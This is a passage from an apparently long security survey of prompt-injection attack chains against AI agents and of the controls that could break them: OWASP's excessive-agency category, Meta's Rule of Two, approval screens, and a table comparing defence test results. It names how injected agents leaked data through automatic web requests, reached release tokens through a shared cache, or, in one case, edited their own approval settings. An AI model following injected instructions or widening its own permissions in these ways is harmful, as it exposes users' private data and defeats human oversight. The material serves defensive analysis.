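Some harm never appears in a request that COBRA can check. A shop's checkout may send an item number without a price, so COBRA has to rely on what the agent read from the screen. Two comments may go to the same address and differ only in that one is abusive. COBRA also doesn't inspect mail that a desktop program sends by another route or changes to local files, though the fixed plan still limits which of these actions the agent attempts.

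COBRA could stop the leak from a PleaseFix invitation at two points. A plan for accepting a meeting would have no step for opening files, and the branch would not permit a request to the attacker's website. COBRA would offer much less protection against the forged click in Claude for Chrome, because the task would reach the planner as the user's own choice and the planner would write a valid plan for reading the mail.

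## What the chains have in common and which controls could break them

In every chain described so far, an agent acted for someone who had no right to the data or system it then used. The table compares eight of these chains and lists the repairs as vendors or researchers reported them. The last column is an inference about which control would have broken each chain with the least disruption to the agent's users. Zenity confirmed in testing that the control listed for Comet worked, but the others are inferred only from the published accounts.

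| Chain | Untrusted input | Permission held | Way out or onward | Confirmed harm | Repair made (fact) | Narrowest control (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An outsider's email | Reading whatever the user could read | An image the browser loaded | None known | Microsoft closed the flaw on its servers | Stop answers from triggering automatic web requests |
| SearchLeak | Text in a link | Reading whatever the user could read | An automatic browser request | None known | Microsoft closed the flaw on its servers | Stop answers from triggering automatic web requests |
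| GitHub connector | A public issue | Reading private repositories and writing to public ones | A public pull request | None (demonstration) | GitHub added filters and an optional Lockdown mode | Limit the token to one repository |
| Azure DevOps | A pull request description | The reviewer's access to other projects | A pipeline run and a comment | None (demonstration) | None at disclosure | Limit the agent to the project under review |
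| Cline | An issue title | Running commands and writing to a shared cache | A release job that held publishing tokens | An unauthorized release, probably through this chain | Cline removed the agent, stopped using the cache in release jobs and later revoked the token | Keep the cache out of release jobs |
| Gemini CLI | A public issue | Editing issues, with secrets in reach | The text of an issue | None (private test) | Google fixed the flaw in four days | Have an ordinary program apply the labels |
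| Comet's file access | A calendar invitation | Opening local files and visiting websites | A request to the attacker's website | None reported | Perplexity stopped the agent from opening local files | Stop the agent from opening local files |
| Claude for Chrome | A click forged by another extension | Reading Gmail, documents and the calendar | A fixed task, which can run without approval | None reported | None as of July 14, 2026 | Reject clicks made by software |

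All of these controls are rules in ordinary software, and none depends on the model recognizing an attack. Each would stop the chain as disclosed but not necessarily a variation on it. Comet's first patch, for example, did not cover another way of addressing the same files.

### Reading, acting and indirect authority

In EchoLeak, Copilot had no tool for sending data outside the company, so the danger began with how much it could read. Limiting that access would have made the product worse. A better control is to restrict where data can go after Copilot reads it, either with information-flow labels or by blocking automatic web requests.

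Controls on outgoing data do little about an agent that can act too freely. The agent in Azure DevOps started a pipeline in another project, which could have changed working software even if no data had leaked. The coding agent Amp could edit its own approval settings and then run commands. A designer can instead remove the tool or, as Progent does, check each call against a rule before it runs.

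The most damaging step in the Cline chain happened in a separate program, the release job. The agent could not publish software, but it could alter cached files that the release job used. A list of the agent's tools would not have revealed this route, or the browser's part in EchoLeak. A reviewer has to find every program that uses the agent's output and check what each one is allowed to do. The best fix may also be in one of those programs, as it was when Cline's release jobs stopped using the cache.

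Chu divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, its memory, its tools and the outside software it depends on, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. But a control can limit an attack without detecting it. For example, a narrowly scoped GitHub token would have kept the user's salary out of the public pull request.

### When the task needs the permissions

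Least privilege alone would have stopped several of these chains. An agent doesn't need to run commands to sort issues, and it doesn't need access to another project's wiki to review a pull request.

Least privilege would have broken the EchoLeak chain if Microsoft had applied it to the browser as well as to Copilot, since the browser can display an answer without contacting a third-party server. Limiting only Copilot's permissions would not have stopped the attack, because the search had to cover anything the user might ask about. SearchLeak is similar.

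The password chain in Comet is harder to prevent this way. An agent that signs in to websites needs some access to the user's passwords and must be able to send them to a site. A tighter design might release only the login for the site the user named. That would limit the loss but still leave the agent with a dangerous permission.

Least privilege also can't protect a developer who wants an agent to check a public library against private code, or a user who wants one to answer routine mail. A useful control for these jobs has to depend on what the agent has already read.

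### OWASP's "excessive agency"

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, has a separate category for agents with too much power. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model malfunction. The category therefore covers a model's own mistakes as well as injections.

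OWASP names three root causes. An agent has excessive functionality if it has tools it doesn't need, and excessive permissions if its tools have more rights in other systems than the job requires. It has excessive autonomy if it can take serious actions without an independent check. In OWASP's example, an assistant that only summarizes mail uses a plugin that can also send it, and a stranger's email makes the assistant forward private information. The developer could prevent this with a read-only plugin, a read-only login, or a requirement that the user press "send". OWASP also advises against open-ended tools, such as one that runs any shell command. It recommends logging and rate limits only to reduce the damage.

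Cline's agent fits this category well because it could run any command and started without anyone watching. The category is less useful for the assistant that answers routine mail. OWASP judges functionality and permissions by what the job needs, and this job needs both reading and sending mail. Only the assistant's autonomy can be excessive, so the main remaining remedy is to have it ask the user for approval.

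OWASP (2026) replaced the 2025 list on August 3 and moved excessive agency from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP now tells designers to assume that injections will eventually succeed and to restrict what the model may do. David C had already given much the same advice.

The new ranking combines practitioners' votes with incident data, weighted three to one according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary of the list by the security vendor Invicti. Zenity's Michael Bargury says in a statement published with OWASP's announcement (2026) that the votes and data agree most clearly on excessive agency. Invicti repeats this but also calls sensitive information disclosure the only entry where they fully agree. Even firm agreement on excessive agency would not show how common prompt injection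 is, because that category includes harm from a model's own errors.

The 2026 entry refers readers to a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, for cases where the model is an actor and not just a component. OWASP (2025) released that list in December 2025. In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, to extend its guidance toward enforcing rules while agents run.

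### Meta's Rule of Two

Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) would allow an agent no more than two of three properties in a session: it can process untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Under the rule, if an agent needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve what it does.

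Meta applies the rule to an email assistant:

| Properties kept | What the assistant may do | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Read mail only from trusted senders, and send freely | A way to reach the agent |
| A and C | Read any mail and send, but without private data | Anything valuable to take |
| A and B | Read everything, but send only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft | A way to get data out |

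Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta but widened it. Property C includes changing things, so the rule also covers an agent that could delete files or move money without leaking anything.

An agent can also switch between configurations during a session. In Meta's example, it does research on the web and then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It may already have read an injection by then, so it must not be able to send out what it reads next. Meta's example mentions only communication, but an injection could also make the agent damage internal files if it can still change them, so a designer would have to remove that ability too.

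The diagram published with the rule, reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every combination of two properties "Safe". That is too strong, since an agent with A and C but no private data could still send abuse in its user's name. Meta does warn in its text that designs that follow the rule can still fail, and that the rule supplements least privilege rather than replaces it.

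It can also be hard to tell which properties an agent has. Before EchoLeak, someone who checked Copilot's tools would have found A and B but no way to contact an outsider. Cline's agent worked on a public repository and held no publishing credentials, so a reviewer might have concluded that it had only A and C. In each case another program supplied the missing property. A reviewer applying the Rule of Two therefore has to consider the agent's authority, including what it can cause through other programs.

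Meta accepts that some agents won't fit the rule, such as background processes that can't conveniently stop for approval. It is researching whether other models could supervise them. One of the rule's main advantages is that it limits the damage even when a model makes the wrong decision. Relying on a supervising model would weaken that advantage, because an attacker could try to fool the supervising model too.

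### What a user can judge from an approval screen

OWASP and Meta both rely on human approval when an agent needs dangerous permissions, but its value depends on what the person can see. In the GitHub demonstration, a request to read a private repository would have looked like ordinary work. The request to open a public pull request was easier to judge, provided the screen showed the full text, including the salary. Approval is therefore most informative at the last step, when the content and the recipient are final. Showing where the data came from would also help, as Kolluri and colleagues suggest. In Azure DevOps, the reviewer would have had a good reason to refuse the pipeline run if the screen had named the other project.

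Some harmful steps happen without anyone being asked to approve them. In EchoLeak, the browser loaded the image automatically, and nobody was present to approve what Cline's agent did. The forged click in Claude for Chrome does trigger an approval request in the default mode, but the request is for a task the user might plausibly have started.

People also get used to approving requests. If an agent makes 500 requests and one is malicious, a user who approves them all without looking is right 499 times, so experience does little to correct the habit. There is little evidence on how often this happens with agents. Invariant gave no figures for users who choose "Always Allow", and Meta mentions a user "blindly confirming" a warning only as an example of how a design can fail. The experiments on Progent and FIDES assumed a careful reviewer. They measured how often the agent would need approval,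 but not how often a real person would catch an attack.

Reducing the number of approval requests, as Prudentia does, should still help. Approval probably protects users most when requests are rare, the action is hard to undo and the user knows what to expect, such as the landlord's name on a rent payment.

The approval step also has to be placed where neither the agent nor an attacker can bypass it. OWASP suggests that the system carrying out the action could enforce it. npm's staged publishing works this way, unlike the approval steps that Cline and Amp relied on.

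### The strongest test of each control

The next table shows the most demanding test described so far for each kind of control. Results are attack success rates unless the table shows another unit.

| Control | Strongest attacker in a test | Result | Utility cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added prompts (spotlighting, sandwiching) | Adaptive, with automated search | Above 95% | None measured on AgentDyn without attacks |
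| Training (Meta SecAlign) | Adaptive, with automated search | 96% | No clear loss on AgentDyn |
| Filter (PIGuard) | Adaptive, with automated search | 71% | From 53.3% to 10.0% on AgentDyn |
| More robust model (Claude Opus 5) | A fixed set of strong attacks, with 15 attempts | 2.0% | Not reported |
| Rules for tool calls (Progent) | Automated search for six rounds, without knowing which defense it faced | 7.7%, compared with 52.4% undefended | At most 7 points on AgentDojo, but from 53.3% to 6.7% on AgentDyn |
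| Separate permissions for each agent (CapScope) | Static | 3 of 75 attacks | 68 repairs instead of 72, in more than twice the time |
| Fixed plan with data labels (CaMeL) | Static | 0% | From 84% to 77% on AgentDojo with a strong model, but from 53.3% to 0% on AgentDyn |
| Data labels with step-by-step planning (FIDES) | Static | 0% | From about 82% to 52% on AgentDojo |
| Gateway and executor (SecureClaw) | Static | 4 of 629 attacks | From 70.1% to 60.8% on AgentDojo |
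| Short hints to the planner (Twin Agent) | Adaptive, with automated search | 4.7% | Almost none overall |
| Limits for each branch (COBRA) | Knew the design but could not see the plan | 0 of 199 attacks | From 51.0% to 38.8% on OSWorld-MCP with Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Blocking one route (Comet's file access) | Researchers checking the repair | First patch failed, second one worked | Little for most browsing |
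| User approval | None, because the studies assumed a careful reviewer | Unknown | Interruptions |

The rates come from different models, tasks and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the controls. Many of the controls with the lowest rates faced the weakest attackers, and some would probably do worse in a harder test. This is less of a concern for CaMeL's fixed plan. Progent and Twin Agent did fairly well against automated attacks, but neither faced a test as broad as the one by Nasr and colleagues.

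The utility figures also depend heavily on the benchmark, as the rows for Progent and CaMeL show. In their survey of injection research, Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested eight defenses on their own benchmark, AgentPI, in which the right action depends on what the agent finds along the way. None of the defenses combined high trustworthiness (security and explainability), high utility and low latency. Defenses that controlled the agent's actions could enforce strict limits, but they often needed up to three times the resources to run or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. Text filters needed few resources but failed against sophisticated attacks.

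These benchmark results don't cover several of the narrow controls in the incident table, such as a token for one repository or a release job without a shared cache. The argument for those controls is based on how ordinary software works. The remaining risks are that someone sets the limit incorrectly or overlooks another attack route. The controls hinder a job if it needs something they forbid.

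### What disclosed cases say about frequency

Of the eight chains in the incident table, only Cline's is linked to a known attack on a real company. The others are demonstrations, or flaws that researchers reported without evidence that anyone had exploited them. Researchers tend to choose well-known products and to publish when an attack works. Their cases show that a chain is possible and which permissions it needs, but not how many agents are attacked or how often the attacks succeed.

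OWASP's 2026 list draws on a much larger collection of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Invicti. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, but practitioners voted it the greatest risk. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation that security teams fight injection hard and so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further, taking the low count as a sign that the defenses are working.

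That may be part of the explanation, but the count would also be low if few people attempted injections or if victims rarely noticed them. An EchoLeak victim would have seen little more than a broken image. The count could also miss injections filed under their effects, such as a leak listed as sensitive information disclosure or a harmful action listed as excessive agency. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products, so EchoLeak would have a single entry however often attackers had used it, if at all.

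OWASP's quarterly reports don't fill this gap. OWASP describes its report on January to early April 2026 as not exhaustive, and the next two as selections, with only six cases for the second quarter. The reports also mix different kinds of incident. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes a case from the first report in which attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help them break into Mexican government agencies, exposing roughly 150 GB of data. Those attackers used AI as a tool rather than hijacking someone else's agent.

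The 2025 edition of OWASP's report on the state of agent security listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition lists catalogued flaws, vendor advisories and breach reports, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). Real incidents have therefore become better documented, and perhaps more common. In one, a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to connect to models, was available for three hours in March 2026, during which there were nearly 47,000 downloads. As with Cline, users could get the malicious version through an ordinary update.

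That article's headline seems to conflict with the low count of injections in OWASP's Top 10 data, possibly because the article is about failures in agents and the Top 10 covers all applications built on language models. Chu acknowledges that a systematic search of the academic literature leaves out vendor advisories, conference talks and red-team reports, where many of these chains would appear.

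To estimate reliably how often attacks happen, companies would have to report them consistently, including failed ones, and say how many agents they run. Europe's newest reporting requirement took effect on September 11, 2026, but Constantin (2026) writes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that it has a different aim.
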